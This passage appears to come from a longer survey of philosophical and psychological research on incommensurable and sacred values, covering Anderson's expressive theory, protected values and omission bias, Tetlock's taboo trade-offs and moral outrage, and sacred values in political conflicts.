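In Anderson's view, an attitude is rational only if people would endorse it from a common point of view, which they reach by exchanging reasons under certain conditions. She therefore does not accept a norm merely because a community has it. Piper reports that nobody competent to take part may be excluded, and that everyone has equal authority to criticise and make proposals. Participants must also apply their reasons consistently and accept that their actual attitudes may never fully match the rational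 ones. Under these conditions, participants would be unlikely to endorse racist norms, because the people those norms demean would have an equal voice.

A community can also be wrong about what its own practices express. Anderson and Pildes recall that Americans once commonly thought businessmen could respectfully compliment female colleagues on their looks. They argue that the compliments insulted many working women even before people generally recognised the insult. Men did not treat one another this way at work, and the compliments fitted a long tradition of keeping women out of responsible positions.

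*Value in Ethics and Economics* (1995), a review in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia* of Anderson's book of the same title, argues that her account of rationality cannot rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies. The reviewer thinks, however, that this failure allows the theory to account for racism's complexity. One difficulty is that giving everyone equal authority is already an egalitarian commitment, which a convinced racist will reject from the start. Anderson cannot easily show that he is irrational by describing a discussion he sees no reason to join.

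Piper worries, conversely, that Anderson gives the community too much power over what counts as rational. Piper imagines a man who has lived among three cultures and been ostracised by all of them. He values solitude, silence and facing his own mortality, and he can explain how his experience led him to do so. Members of these cultures would not endorse his values, and he may reasonably think it pointless to argue with them. Yet his values are coherent and make sense given his life, so Piper concludes that they are rational without anyone else's endorsement.

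Piper also doubts that people need shared norms to have an attitude. In a television commercial, a man takes a woman to an expensive candlelit dinner and gives her what looks like a ring box. Inside is a ceramic pin with a clown's face. Even if he has expressed his love badly, he may still love her. Anderson says that when a society lacks the norms to express an attitude, people should invent them. Piper replies that they could do so only if they already had the attitude. This objection is convincing, but Anderson loses little by conceding it. She could still hold that people need some public standard for others to recognise what their acts express.

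### When expression leaves people worse off

Consequentialists ask why it should matter what an act expresses if the act leaves people worse off. Anderson and Pildes answer that this question treats expression as a goal, when it is a constraint on how people pursue their goals. People follow the rules of grammar without trying to produce as many grammatical sentences as possible. Likewise, a benevolent person aims to help others, not to display benevolence. Someone who ignored the results of her acts would fail to care about the people those acts affect. Anderson and Pildes add that results matter because people are worth caring about.

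This answer deals well with many apparent conflicts. Suppose custom requires mourners to wash a body by hand, and the body carries a deadly infection. Anderson can say that people who cared about the mourners would find another way to honour the dead.

But the answer does not remove every conflict, because Anderson allows people to pursue good results only by means compatible with caring about others in the right way. This sometimes rules out the act with the best results. If a consequentialist asks what justifies the loss, Anderson can say only that nobody with the right attitudes would perform that act. This will not persuade someone who thinks the right attitude is to want people's lives to go as well as possible.

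The legal scholar Matthew Adler poses a related dilemma. If a contemptuous message has no effect on anyone, it is hard to see why it matters. If it matters because it humiliates people or lowers their standing, a consequentialist can count those effects too. Anderson and Pildes object that Adler would hold a state responsible for how its citizens feel about a demeaning law but not for the state's own contempt in passing it.

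They also accuse him of confusing expressing an attitude with communicating it in words. Some attitudes can be adequately expressed only through actions. For example, if a judge told a violent criminal that the state condemned his crime but then released him without punishment, the public would conclude that the judge did not mean it.

### The right act for the wrong reason

On Anderson's theory, someone can choose the right option and still fail to value people properly. Suppose you nurse your mother through the winter because you estimated that her life was worth more than the friendship. She receives the same care and lives just as long as she would if you had stayed out of love. But you have treated her as the larger of two amounts, so your staying does not express a child's love for a parent. A friend who turns down the billionaire because she values her friendship with Eve at two million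 dollars also makes the right choice, but she values Eve in the way people value things they might sell.

Anderson and Pildes would call this an expressive harm, which a person suffers when others treat her according to principles that express an inappropriate attitude towards her. If your neighbours casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn, they leave you with litter and also show disregard for you, whereas if the wind blows the same bottles out of their bin, you have only the litter. The neighbours' disregard is a harm even if they didn't intend to send you a message.

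There is evidence that people respond to the attitudes behind an act as well as to its results. In *Beyond Homo Economicus*, Anderson (2000) discusses experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which participants played firms and workers for real money. Firms commonly offered higher wages than they could expect to recover from enforceable effort, and workers responded by working considerably harder than they had to. Fehr and Gächter suggest that people react to the intentions they see in an offer as well as to the incentive itself.

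A consequentialist can accept these findings and count people's reactions among the consequences of a choice. It is harder for a consequentialist to explain what seems wrong when a mother never learns how her child decided. Part of it is that a child who stayed because of a calculation would have left if the friendship had scored a little higher. A consequentialist can object that such a child is less reliable. But many people would still feel that something was missing if the child's calculations always favoured the mother, and Anderson's theory explains why.

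## Protected values and how firmly people hold them

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that many people think about certain goods somewhat as Anderson does, caring about what they take part in as well as what results. They called a value protected if it resists trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. Psychologists can look for protected values with a questionnaire because these values belong to individuals, unlike Tetlock's sacred values, which belong to a community.

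A typical item names an action, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, and offers three answers: I do not object, the action is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or it is "not acceptable no matter how great the benefits". Anyone who picks the third answer counts as having a protected value for fish species.

People often say that an action is unacceptable whatever its benefits. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, read thirteen actions to fifty students, who on average ruled out 57 per cent of them in this way. Ninety per cent ruled out a company dumping its rubbish in a river, but only 28 per cent ruled out eating tuna from boats that kill many dolphins. Taken literally, such an answer places an infinite value on avoiding the action. If a government averaged people's valuations, one infinite value would make the whole average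 infinite, so a single respondent could decide a policy.

### Rules about actions

Baron and Spranca hypothesised that protected values come from rules about what to do, which philosophers call deontological rules, and not from rankings of outcomes. For example, an opponent of abortion might learn that a family-planning programme abroad carries out abortions but reduces their total number. If all she wanted was as few abortions as possible, she would want her government to fund the programme. Baron and Spranca argued that she might still object because it carries out abortions.

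Baron and Ritov (2009), in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, argue that protected values against failing to act are rare because they could create infinite obligations. People can keep a rule that only forbids an action. An emergency-room doctor who goes home to dinner, for example, doesn't break an absolute rule against killing patients, but she does break an absolute rule to save every patient she can.

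If protected values are rules about actions, people who hold them should show other signs. In 1996, Lim and Baron looked for these signs among 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. They listed twenty actions, such as logging untouched forest and exporting toxic waste to poorer countries, and compared students who opposed an action under any circumstances with those who opposed it unless the benefits were great enough.

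| Predicted sign | Statement | Agreement among those opposed, but not absolutely | Agreement among those opposed absolutely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity to quantity | It is worse if twice as many people do this | 50% | 36% |
| Agent relativity | It is wrong to invest in a company or government that does this | 51% | 84% |
| Felt obligation | People are obliged to try to stop this, whatever they think | 58% | 83% |
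| Denial of the trade-off | Those who say anyone needs to do this are being selfish | 60% | 85% |
| Anger | Thinking about this makes me angry (average, from 1 to 7) | 3.3 | 4.3 |

Insensitivity to quantity follows from the hypothesis because felling one forest breaks a rule against logging, just as felling ten does. Agent relativity means it matters to a person whether she is the one who acts. Baron and Spranca tested this by asking about buying the last share on special offer in an objectionable company. If you don't buy it, someone else will, so your refusal changes nothing, yet people with protected values tend to say you should refuse. The anger in the table is anger at the issue, not outrage at people who make the trade.

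Denial is the belief that nobody really has to choose. The statement about selfishness measures it only indirectly, since someone can think her opponents selfish and still admit that the choice is real. Baron and Leshner measured denial more directly by asking people to imagine being president of the United States and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. People said that such choices can always be avoided in 23 per cent of cases when both programmes involved protected values, compared with 12 per cent when neither did.

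Lim and Baron found these signs in all three countries, although students protected different things. Only 9 per cent of the Singaporeans were absolutely opposed to banning offensive works of art, compared with 37 per cent of the Americans.

Insensitivity to quantity is the least distinctive sign of a protected value. Half of the students who opposed an action, but not absolutely, also did not agree that twice as much of it was worse. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, notes that people often judge a good by how important it seems and ignore how much of it is at stake. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, in *Attending to Moral Values*, describe a survey in which people would pay no more to save all the lakes in Ontario than to save one.

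### Harmful acts and harmful omissions

The hypothesis also predicts that people with protected values will be especially unwilling to do harm to prevent greater harm. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) tested this in three experiments. In one problem, a dam threatens twenty species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out two other species downstream. Participants said whether they would open the dam, and then gave the largest number of extinctions they would accept from opening it.

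Someone who only counted species would open the dam even if it destroyed up to nineteen. Most people give far lower numbers in answer to questions of this kind, and some would not open the dam if it destroyed even one species. Psychologists call this omission bias, a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or lesser harm caused by action. In all three experiments, people with protected values showed more omission bias.

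Having a protected value is modestly correlated with accepting less harm. When Baron and Leshner repeated the test with 63 people and eight problems, the correlation between having a protected value and the amount of harm a person would accept averaged −0.18 for a single problem and was −0.35 for people's overall scores. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one.) In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) report that some participants show the opposite bias and prefer to act. They conclude that omission bias comes mostly from a reluctance to cause harm directly, rather than a reluctance to act as such.

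Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values*, objected that this method is lopsided. Anyone who would sacrifice fewer than nineteen species to save twenty counts as biased towards omission, but hardly anyone would sacrifice more than twenty, so the method can rarely detect the opposite bias. They gave 78 students four environmental problems in which acting and not acting had equally good expected results. In one, contaminated water has made 720 children ill. A vaccine would save the health of 240 of them for certain, while doing nothing has a one-in-three chance of saving all 720 and a two-in-three chance of saving none. In other versions, acting was the gamble. Students with protected values on at least three of the problems chose to act 66 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for students with one or none.

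Tanner and Medin also varied the wording, so that some students read about 240 children saved and others about 480 harmed. Such changes in wording, called framing, usually affect what people choose. When acting was the risky option, students with few protected values acted 13 per cent of the time if they read about gains and 69 per cent if they read about losses. For students with many protected values, the figures were 56 and 58 per cent.

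The preference for acting results partly from how Tanner and Medin measured protected values. Baron asks respondents whether an action is wrong however great the benefits. Tanner and Medin asked whether people should take an action, such as vaccinating the children, "no matter how small the benefits". As one would expect, people who said yes went on to vaccinate. The experiment shows that people can have absolute duties as well as absolute prohibitions, and that such duties may be less rare than Baron and Ritov suppose, but it doesn't show that prohibitions make people more willing to act.

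The resistance to framing is harder to explain this way, because the item did not mention gains or losses. We would also expect it from people following a rule, since a duty to vaccinate is the same however someone describes the results. But the comparison relies on only 31 students with many protected values, spread over four versions of the problems.

### Two ways of asking about the dam

Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, suspected that Ritov and Baron's question itself drew attention to the act and away from its results. They gave 74 students the dam problem and two similar ones, about a famine and a forest. Half the students answered as Ritov and Baron's participants had, by saying whether they would open the dam if two species would be lost and then naming the largest loss they would accept. The other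 half instead said yes or no to opening the dam for losses of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species in turn.

With the first method, students with more protected values accepted less harm, as in the earlier experiments (a correlation of −0.57). With the second, they accepted more (0.38). Bartels and Medin suggest that the first method makes people ask whether the act is permissible at all, while a series of possible trades leads them to expect that some trade will happen. They compare this to selling an heirloom. The owner may be reluctant to sell at any price, but if she decides to, her respect for it may lead her to hold out for the best price.

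There are two problems with the reversal. Bartels and Medin treat accepting more harm as a sign of sensitivity to quantity, so a student who says yes five times gets the highest score even though the number never changed her answer. They acknowledge that Baron raised this problem. Baron and Ritov also repeated the comparison online and did not find the reversal. Iliev and colleagues, who include Bartels and Medin, report this failure and say they do not know why it occurred. The result from the first method is therefore much better supported than that from the second.

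Wording does affect answers in other studies. Iliev and colleagues describe experiments in which Sachdeva and Medin asked some people whether a given amount of harm was less wrong than twice that amount, and others whether twice the amount was worse. The two questions are logically equivalent. Among people with protected values, 38 per cent of answers to the first question took account of quantity, compared with 84 per cent of answers to the second. Wording cannot fully explain why people disregard quantity, though, because Lim and Baron also asked whether twice as much was "worse", and only 36 per cent of their absolute opponents agreed.

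How firmly people hold to a protected value also depends on whether they compare the options directly. Bartels (2008) described officials who either gave a vaccine that would kill 480 children or let a disease kill 600. When participants judged each decision separately, those with protected values were less likely to approve of giving the vaccine. When they saw both decisions on one page, people with and without protected values strongly preferred giving the vaccine. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people treat the rule against killing as absolute, because withholding the vaccine would have kept the rule.

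In preregistered experiments, Berman and Kupor (2020) found a similar change. Participants who refused to do harm for a benefit when they could avoid it became willing to do more harm for more benefit once some harm was unavoidable. This is easier to reconcile with a rule, because when every option breaks the rule, people can only compare amounts.

### Counterexamples and small risks

Baron and Leshner suspected that many people claim absolute values without thinking of exceptions, much as someone might agree that all apples are red and forget the green ones. They asked participants to imagine a benefit that would justify an action the participants had ruled out. In one experiment, the share of answers expressing a protected value fell from 48 to 34 per cent on the items they challenged, but barely changed on the others, going from 46 to 47 per cent.

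Most of the exceptions people thought of exchanged like for like, such as losing one species to save several. Such answers show that the value is not absolute, but a person who would cut down one forest to save ten has not agreed to the taboo trade-off of cutting it down for money. However, the participants had just answered questions about exchanges of this kind, which may have suggested the examples.

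Many people also kept a protected value after thinking of an exception to it. In interviews, fifty students found counterexamples to about half of their protected values but withdrew only about a tenth of them. Those who did withdraw values may have done so to please the researcher, who had told them that some of their answers might not really be protected values.

Lowering the risk had a clearer effect. In another experiment, 49 people acted as regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, drive a wild plant to extinction. Some said they would accept it only if it did no harm, or would reject it even then. Yet when the benefit was certain, these participants approved it in 43 per cent of cases where the chance of harm was one in ten million, and in about 8 per cent where it was one in ten.

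One explanation is that people treat a chance of one in ten million as zero. This doesn't address the formal problem of how an absolute value should deal with tiny risks. Baron and Leshner therefore varied the amount of harm as well, from one occurrence to 125. People became less willing to accept the harm as the number grew, and this effect was about as large for protected values as for others. This contradicts the claim that protected values are insensitive to quantity. But each person rated sixteen combinations in a single table, with the numbers in rising order, which may have encouraged them to vary their answers.

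Lichtenstein and colleagues note that some people keep refusing trade-offs even when researchers make the risk or cost very small. Still, Baron and Leshner's summary of protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held" fits many of the answers.

### A rule, a preference or a pose

People might claim absolute values to impress others or to gain an advantage in bargaining. Baron and Leshner accept that negotiators do this, but it is less likely to explain answers to a questionnaire that affects no one. Lim and Baron asked students whether it is all right to exaggerate one's opposition in public. Students agreed slightly more often for actions they opposed absolutely (50 per cent) than for actions they merely opposed (43 per cent), but the difference was reversed for many of the actions. This is weak evidence, since someone who exaggerates may not admit it.

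Reactions that are hard to fake are better evidence. Iliev and colleagues describe an experiment in which people named the colour of printed words as fast as they could. People on either side of the abortion debate who cared a great deal about it took longer over words such as "fetus" than over neutral words, while people who cared less did not. The delay shows that the concern is sincere, but not that it is absolute.

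Alternatively, people with protected values may simply have very strong preferences and overstate them. This would explain why they accept small risks, but not why they are less willing to open the dam, since a person who cared more than others about the survival of species should be more willing to open it. Nor does it explain why someone would refuse to buy a share that another investor will buy anyway. If these people have a strong preference, it must be partly about what they themselves do.

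The evidence best fits the view that protected values are rules about actions, which people state more broadly than they would apply them. When Baron and Leshner offered a wider choice of answers, people said in 28 per cent of cases that an action was unacceptable as a general rule but that they would make exceptions if they were sure enough. In 34 per cent, they still could not imagine any exception. They said in only 9 per cent of cases that exceptions exist but people cannot recognise them, so it is best never to act on them. Few people, then, seem to regard their rules as the precaution against bad judgement that Moore has in mind.

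### The cost of a simple rule

The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman gives a different account of why such rules appeal to people. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, an article adapted from his 2025 book *The Cost of Conviction*, he argues that they remove the hardest part of a decision. A house buyer has to work out how much extra commuting each additional foot of floor space is worth, but someone who never drinks does not have to ask whether she has had enough. The rule also lets her feel that she is doing right, not just saving herself trouble. Sloman uses the term "sacred values" for rules about action of the kind Baron and Spranca describe.

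Sloman thinks this simplicity makes people less able to compromise. He cites an experiment by the political scientist Morgan Marietta, who had students read arguments about issues such as gun ownership and the death penalty. Some arguments were about consequences, and others were absolute and ignored them. The absolute arguments did not change the students' opinions, but they made students more likely to say that an issue was too important for normal democratic politics. Sloman admits to the same tendency. He wants governments to require that all new cars be electric, and does not think voters should interfere.

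Sloman accepts that a good citizen needs some sacred values, such as not harming others. But he thinks people could discuss most political issues in terms of consequences, and would often find that they want the same ones. Supporters and opponents of gun control, for instance, both want fewer murders. This advice works less well when people object to taking part in something. An opponent of abortion may refuse to fund a family-planning programme even though they know it reduces the number of abortions.

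## Moral outrage at taboo trade-offs

People with protected values often think they must keep their rules and also stop others from breaking them. Tetlock's sacred-value-protection model describes how communities enforce such rules and how people react when they catch themselves thinking about breaking one.

Psychologists have often pictured people as amateur scientists, who want to know what causes what, or as amateur economists, who want to get the most from their choices. Tetlock and colleagues also picture people as amateur theologians, who want to protect their community's values from contamination. A citizen who won't even discuss selling her vote is a poor economist because she ignores a possible gain, but she is protecting democracy.

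The psychological model uses Raz's idea of constitutive incommensurability but relies on a weaker claim. Raz has to show that friendship and money really are incomparable, at least for people who have friends. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, call two values constitutively incommensurable whenever people believe that weighing one against the other undermines it. Chang's objections therefore weaken the model only slightly, because people may be furious at a comparison even if a philosopher can prove that it is possible.

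Tetlock and colleagues predict that people who see someone consider a taboo trade-off will respond with moral outrage. They will think badly of the person's character, feel anger or contempt, and want to punish both that person and anyone who declines to join in the punishment. Tetlock and colleagues also predict that people who feel tainted by considering such a trade-off themselves will try to reaffirm the value, which Tetlock calls moral cleansing. If the comparison itself is what offends observers, they should judge someone more harshly the longer she deliberates, even if she makes the right choice.

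### Votes, babies and kidneys

To test the prediction about outrage, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994. The students judged five routine trade-offs, such as paying someone to clean a house, and nine taboo ones, which involved buying things that Americans could not legally sell. These included votes, body parts, the right to adopt an orphan, and a substitute to serve the buyer's prison sentence. The students said whether they would ban each exchange, how angry it made them, and whether someone willing to permit it must be cruel, irrational or crazy. On a combined scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo trade-offs and 2.68 for the routine ones.

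Libertarians were the exception and showed hardly any annoyance at the taboo trade-offs. Their written comments suggest that they were angry instead at busybodies who invent injuries to third parties to justify new regulations. Socialists found even the routine purchases more offensive than other students did, and liberals objected more than conservatives to paying doctors and lawyers. We would expect these differences if communities draw the line between sacred and secular in different places.

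However, the groups were small, with only 12 students classified as libertarians and 14 as socialists. The selection criteria also partly determined the result. Students qualified as libertarians only if they opposed state interference in any form of consensual sex, so it is not surprising that they declined to ban prostitution, one of the nine taboo trade-offs.

### A liver or a million dollars

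The second experiment tested the more unusual prediction, about deliberation. Tetlock and colleagues asked 228 people to judge Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, Robert could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or spend it on other things, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic version, he had to give the only available liver to either Johnny or an equally sick six-year-old. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others read that he found it very difficult and made it only after much thought.

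| Robert's choice | What he decided | Outrage if he decided slowly | Outrage if he decided quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny or $1,000,000 | Kept the money for the hospital | 5.71 | 5.14 |
| Johnny or $1,000,000 | Saved Johnny | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| Johnny or another child | Saved Johnny | 3.05 | 4.43 |
| Johnny or another child | Saved the other child | 3.33 | 4.31 |

People were angriest when Robert kept the money. But they also thought considerably worse of him for saving Johnny slowly than for saving him at once, although Johnny got his liver either way. When Robert had to choose between two children, people instead condemned him more for deciding quickly. It made little difference which child he saved.

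These results fit Anderson's view that we judge an act together with the reasons behind it. They are hard to explain if people care only about outcomes, or if they simply admire careful thought. But Tetlock and colleagues varied two things at once, because the Robert who decided slowly also found the decision difficult. Participants may have objected to his being tempted by the money, rather than to the time he spent comparing it with a child's life. They may also have worried that a director who nearly kept the money this time might keep it next time, which would concern even someone who cared only about outcomes.

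### Moral cleansing

Tetlock and colleagues also tested for moral cleansing in both experiments. In the first, students rated how willing they were to help fight a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before reading about the taboo trade-offs and half afterwards. Liberals averaged 4.35 out of 7 before and 5.68 after, and conservatives averaged 4.48 before and 5.46 after. The order made no difference among libertarians, who liked the proposal, or socialists, who already found much ordinary buying and selling distasteful.

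In the hospital experiment, participants said whether they would volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation. Those who had read about the taboo trade-off were more willing (4.88) than those who had read about the tragic one (4.06). They were most willing when Robert had agonised over the money, and about equally so whether or not he saved Johnny. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to be very angry with a man who did the right thing in the end, but felt uneasy that he had nearly done otherwise.

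They also acknowledge that reading about Johnny may have persuaded people that hospitals need more help. This more practical explanation does not fit the results very well. Both versions mentioned a shortage of donors, but a child had to go without a liver only in the tragic version, where there was just one. If people were responding to the need for organs, the tragic version should have produced at least as many volunteers. In both experiments, however, people only said that they would help, which took no effort.

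Some uses of statistics and some hypothetical claims also provoke these reactions. In another of the experiments, 330 people played insurance agents and set a price for fire cover, using figures on how often houses burned in each neighbourhood. Some then learned that most people in the high-risk neighbourhood were Black. Liberals cut their prices by an average of $190, compared with $22 for everyone else. Liberals who learned this also expressed more interest in a rally for racial equality and in events such as an African American art show. In a further experiment, Christian fundamentalists read claims such as that Jesus would have had a different personality if Joseph had left Mary. They were much more outraged than when they read similar claims about ordinary people, and said they would do more for their church in the coming year.

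The insurance experiment raises a problem for Tetlock's model, which predicts that people will repair the particular value under threat. According to the psychologist Claude Steele's rival theory of self-affirmation, people whose self-image has suffered can restore it with almost any good deed. Liberals who had used the racially tainted figures were also more willing to help search for a missing student, which had nothing to do with race, and this favours Steele's theory. But his theory does not easily explain why people who only read about Robert, and had done nothing wrong themselves, would need to restore anything.

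Tetlock and colleagues also thought that people who had already expressed their outrage, or corrected their mistake, might feel less need for moral cleansing. They found no sign of this. Agents who had just lowered the price were as eager to show their commitment to racial equality as those who had not yet had the chance to do so.

### Four ways to respond to a dinner

The model describes how people react when someone threatens a sacred value, but not which values are sacred. Tetlock fills this gap with the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people everywhere build their relationships from four basic models. In communal sharing, members of a group take what they need and give what they can, without keeping count. In authority ranking, people defer to those above them. In equality matching, they take turns and return favours. In market pricing, they exchange things at a rate.

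Fiske and Tetlock illustrate the differences with a meal. If your mother cooks you Thanksgiving dinner, you should thank her with a hug, and asking for the bill would hurt her. If a colleague has you over for dinner, you should invite her back. If the president invites you to a state dinner, you should offer neither money nor a return invitation, though you may feel more loyal afterwards. You should pay only in a restaurant, where a hug is not an acceptable substitute.

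Each model also allows a different amount of arithmetic. Communal sharing only distinguishes members from outsiders. Authority ranking puts people in order but does not say how far apart they are. Equality matching allows addition and subtraction, so members of a car pool can work out who owes two turns. Only market pricing uses ratios, which people need to compare mixed bundles of different goods. Suppose a new member of a five-person car pool offers to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth, because she has a Mercedes. The others could work out what a more comfortable ride is worth, as they do when they buy a car. They would still find her offer selfish and rather offensive, because members of a car pool are expected to take equal turns.

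On this theory, a trade-off becomes taboo when someone applies one model to a relationship that others think belongs to another. Fiske and Tetlock rank the models from communal sharing through authority ranking and equality matching down to market pricing, and predict more outrage the further down someone moves. An offer to buy a kidney moves from communal sharing to market pricing, so it should offend more than an offer to swap an eye for a kidney, which moves only to equality matching. Moving up the list is much less offensive. For example, people can buy a birthday present to give away, but are expected not to sell one they receive. The Tiv of northern Nigeria make a similar distinction, respecting a man who converts food into cattle and scorning one who converts cattle into food.

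Cultures differ in which model they apply to a given activity. Among the Moose of Burkina Faso, neighbours will gladly help build a house in return for beer and future help, but would take an offer of wages as an insult. The Moose were so struck by the French colonists' use of money that they developed a myth in which French parents gave their grown children an itemised bill for their upbringing.

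The theory explains why selling votes and selling babies both cause offence although they have little else in common. Votes belong to equality matching, and the care of children belongs to communal sharing. The theory is worse at predicting how much offence a given trade will cause, because people can classify the same relationship in different ways. Fiske and Tetlock treated military service as an equal obligation when they discussed rich men who paid substitutes to fight in the American Civil War. Three years later, Tetlock and colleagues treated it as a matter of authority. The predicted offence depends on which classification is right, and the theory provides no way to decide between them.

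### Easy choices that feel bad

The participants who judged Robert were evaluating someone else's decision, but Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, asked how such choices feel to the person making them. They had 84 students in Zurich imagine making three decisions. In one taboo trade-off, the student led the council of a flooded village and chose between flood protection and improving the look of the village square. The tragic trade-offs set two serious moral concerns against each other, and the routine one involved choosing a job.

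Students felt slightly worse about the taboo choices than about the routine choice of a job, but found them easier to make. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the difficulty of the taboo choices at 2.34, the routine choice at 2.89 and the tragic choices at 5.25. They rated their negative feelings at 3.28 for the taboo choices, 2.90 for the routine choice and 4.75 for the tragic choices. In a second experiment with 130 students, the differences in difficulty appeared again. The taboo choices also produced slightly more negative feeling than the routine one again, but that difference could have been due to chance.

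Hanselmann and Tanner infer that sacred values work as a shortcut. If only one option involves a sacred value, people can choose it without weighing the options. When both involve one, the shortcut doesn't work and people have to think. This would help explain why observers disliked Robert's hesitation over the money. Someone who struggles with a choice that most people find easy seems not to share their values.

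However, the taboo choices may have been easy because one option was obviously better, whether or not anything sacred was at stake. Hardly anyone wants a prettier square more than protection from floods, and students' preferences in that choice were close to the end of the scale, whereas their preferences between the jobs were more evenly balanced. The experiment had no routine choice as lopsided as the flood choice.

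### Paying for peace

Most of this evidence comes from students judging imaginary cases that don't affect them. Some researchers concluded that the values in such experiments were only "pseudosacred", because people readily gave them up when the costs or benefits became large. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, therefore surveyed people with a great deal at stake: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

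All the participants opposed the compromises in question, but some also said that no benefit to their people could justify them. Ginges and colleagues call these people moral absolutists. They made up 46 per cent of the settlers, who claimed the whole Land of Israel, and 54 per cent of the students, who held both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return sacred.

Each participant read one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the first version of one deal shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank, there would be two states, and Israel would take in no Palestinian refugees. The second version added that the United States would pay Israel a billion dollars a year for a hundred years. In the third, instead of the payment, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. This concession would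 have no practical effect, since Israel would take in no refugees under any version.

The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition to the deal among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it increased both among absolutists. The symbolic concession reduced both among absolutists. It roughly halved the odds that a Palestinian student would express intense anger and disgust, and cut by three-quarters the odds that a settler would strongly support violence. It also halved the odds that a refugee would report joy at the news of a suicide attack. Participants did not seem to think that the concession made the deal more likely to work, so it must have mattered for some other reason.

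Political leaders have similarly asked for an apology or recognition rather than money. In interviews in 2006, a Hamas spokesman said that his side could talk about negotiating over the right of return once Israel apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy of 1948. A former Israeli general said that Israel could deal with Hamas when it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state.

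The absolutists' anger is strong evidence that refusing a deal is not always a bargaining tactic, because someone holding out for a better price should be pleased when the offer improves. But the deals were hypothetical, and Ginges and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction.

In some versions, the added benefit was also not money but a life of peace and prosperity, free from the threat of violence. This caused more anger, even though Tetlock would presumably class safety from violence as sacred, which would make the choice closer to a tragic trade-off and should have reduced the anger. Participants may have heard the promise of safety as a threat of violence if they refused, or they may resent any inducement to give up something sacred.

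### Rewards and sanctions in Iran

Researchers have found similar reactions elsewhere. Ginges and Atran found that students at Indonesian religious schools became less willing to compromise over Islamic law when the offer included a material incentive, according to Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*. Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) studied a much newer issue, Iran's nuclear programme, in *Emerging sacred values*. They asked 75 Iranians about a deal in which Iran would give up the programme and the United States would reduce its military aid to Israel. Those who held the programme sacred liked the deal less if it also gave Iran $40 billion.

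A larger study by Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, added threats and separated nuclear energy from nuclear weapons. Of 1,418 Iranians who answered questions about energy, 14 per cent said that Iran should not stop its programme however great the benefits. These people approved of a deal less, and predicted more public anger at it, if it came with $40 billion or a threat of further sanctions. Neither addition affected other participants' answers. Of another 579 people who answered the same questions about nuclear weapons, a similar proportion held weapons sacred, but money and threats did not lower their approval of the deal.

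The researchers suggest that energy meant more to Iranians as a matter of national sovereignty, and that many religious leaders had declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden. This is plausible, but only 75 people in the weapons study held the programme sacred, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A direct comparison found no statistically significant difference between the two studies. The researchers also combined rewards and threats in the analysis because their effects were similar, so the result provides little information about either alone.

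These findings don't mean that negotiators should leave out material benefits. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* describes a survey of representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians, in which both groups preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The most popular deals combined practical improvements, such as freedom of movement and the release of prisoners, with recognition of Israel as a nation state for the Jewish people. The samples represented whole populations, including the many people who are not absolutists. It may also matter that people think they are owed freedom of movement, whereas a billion dollars a year looks like a price.

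### How officials avoid the anger

Officials with limited budgets cannot avoid taboo trade-offs, since every hospital and road authority has to limit its spending on safety. Fiske and Tetlock describe how officials avoid blame by leaving the decision to committees that few people have heard of, or by hiding it behind appeals to values that everyone shares. A workplace safety agency, for example, will insist that it would never put a price on life, while accepting some deaths to spare businesses the cost of regulation. Opposition politicians have a strong incentive to expose such trade-offs, unless they expect to be in government soon and have to make them too.

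If concealment fails, officials can delay the decision or pass it to someone else. In an experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, participants played regulators deciding whether to allow a drug that would save hundreds of lives but kill some patients through side effects. When they expected to answer publicly for the decision, many wanted to put it off for a year, although they knew a safer drug was very unlikely to appear in that time. They were also eager to pass the decision to another agency. The choice was tragic rather than taboo because it set lives against lives. The result suggests that officials have reason to avoid any decision with identifiable losers, and in a taboo trade-off they also risk seeming not to care.

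### Changing the description

Officials can also redescribe a taboo trade-off, and Tetlock reported that this often wins people over. They can make it seem routine by speaking of costs, benefits and analysis without mentioning what is being exchanged for what. Or they can make it seem tragic by pointing to something sacred on the other side. Scientific American gives the example of organ sales, which people accept more readily when told that such sales are the only way to save lives.

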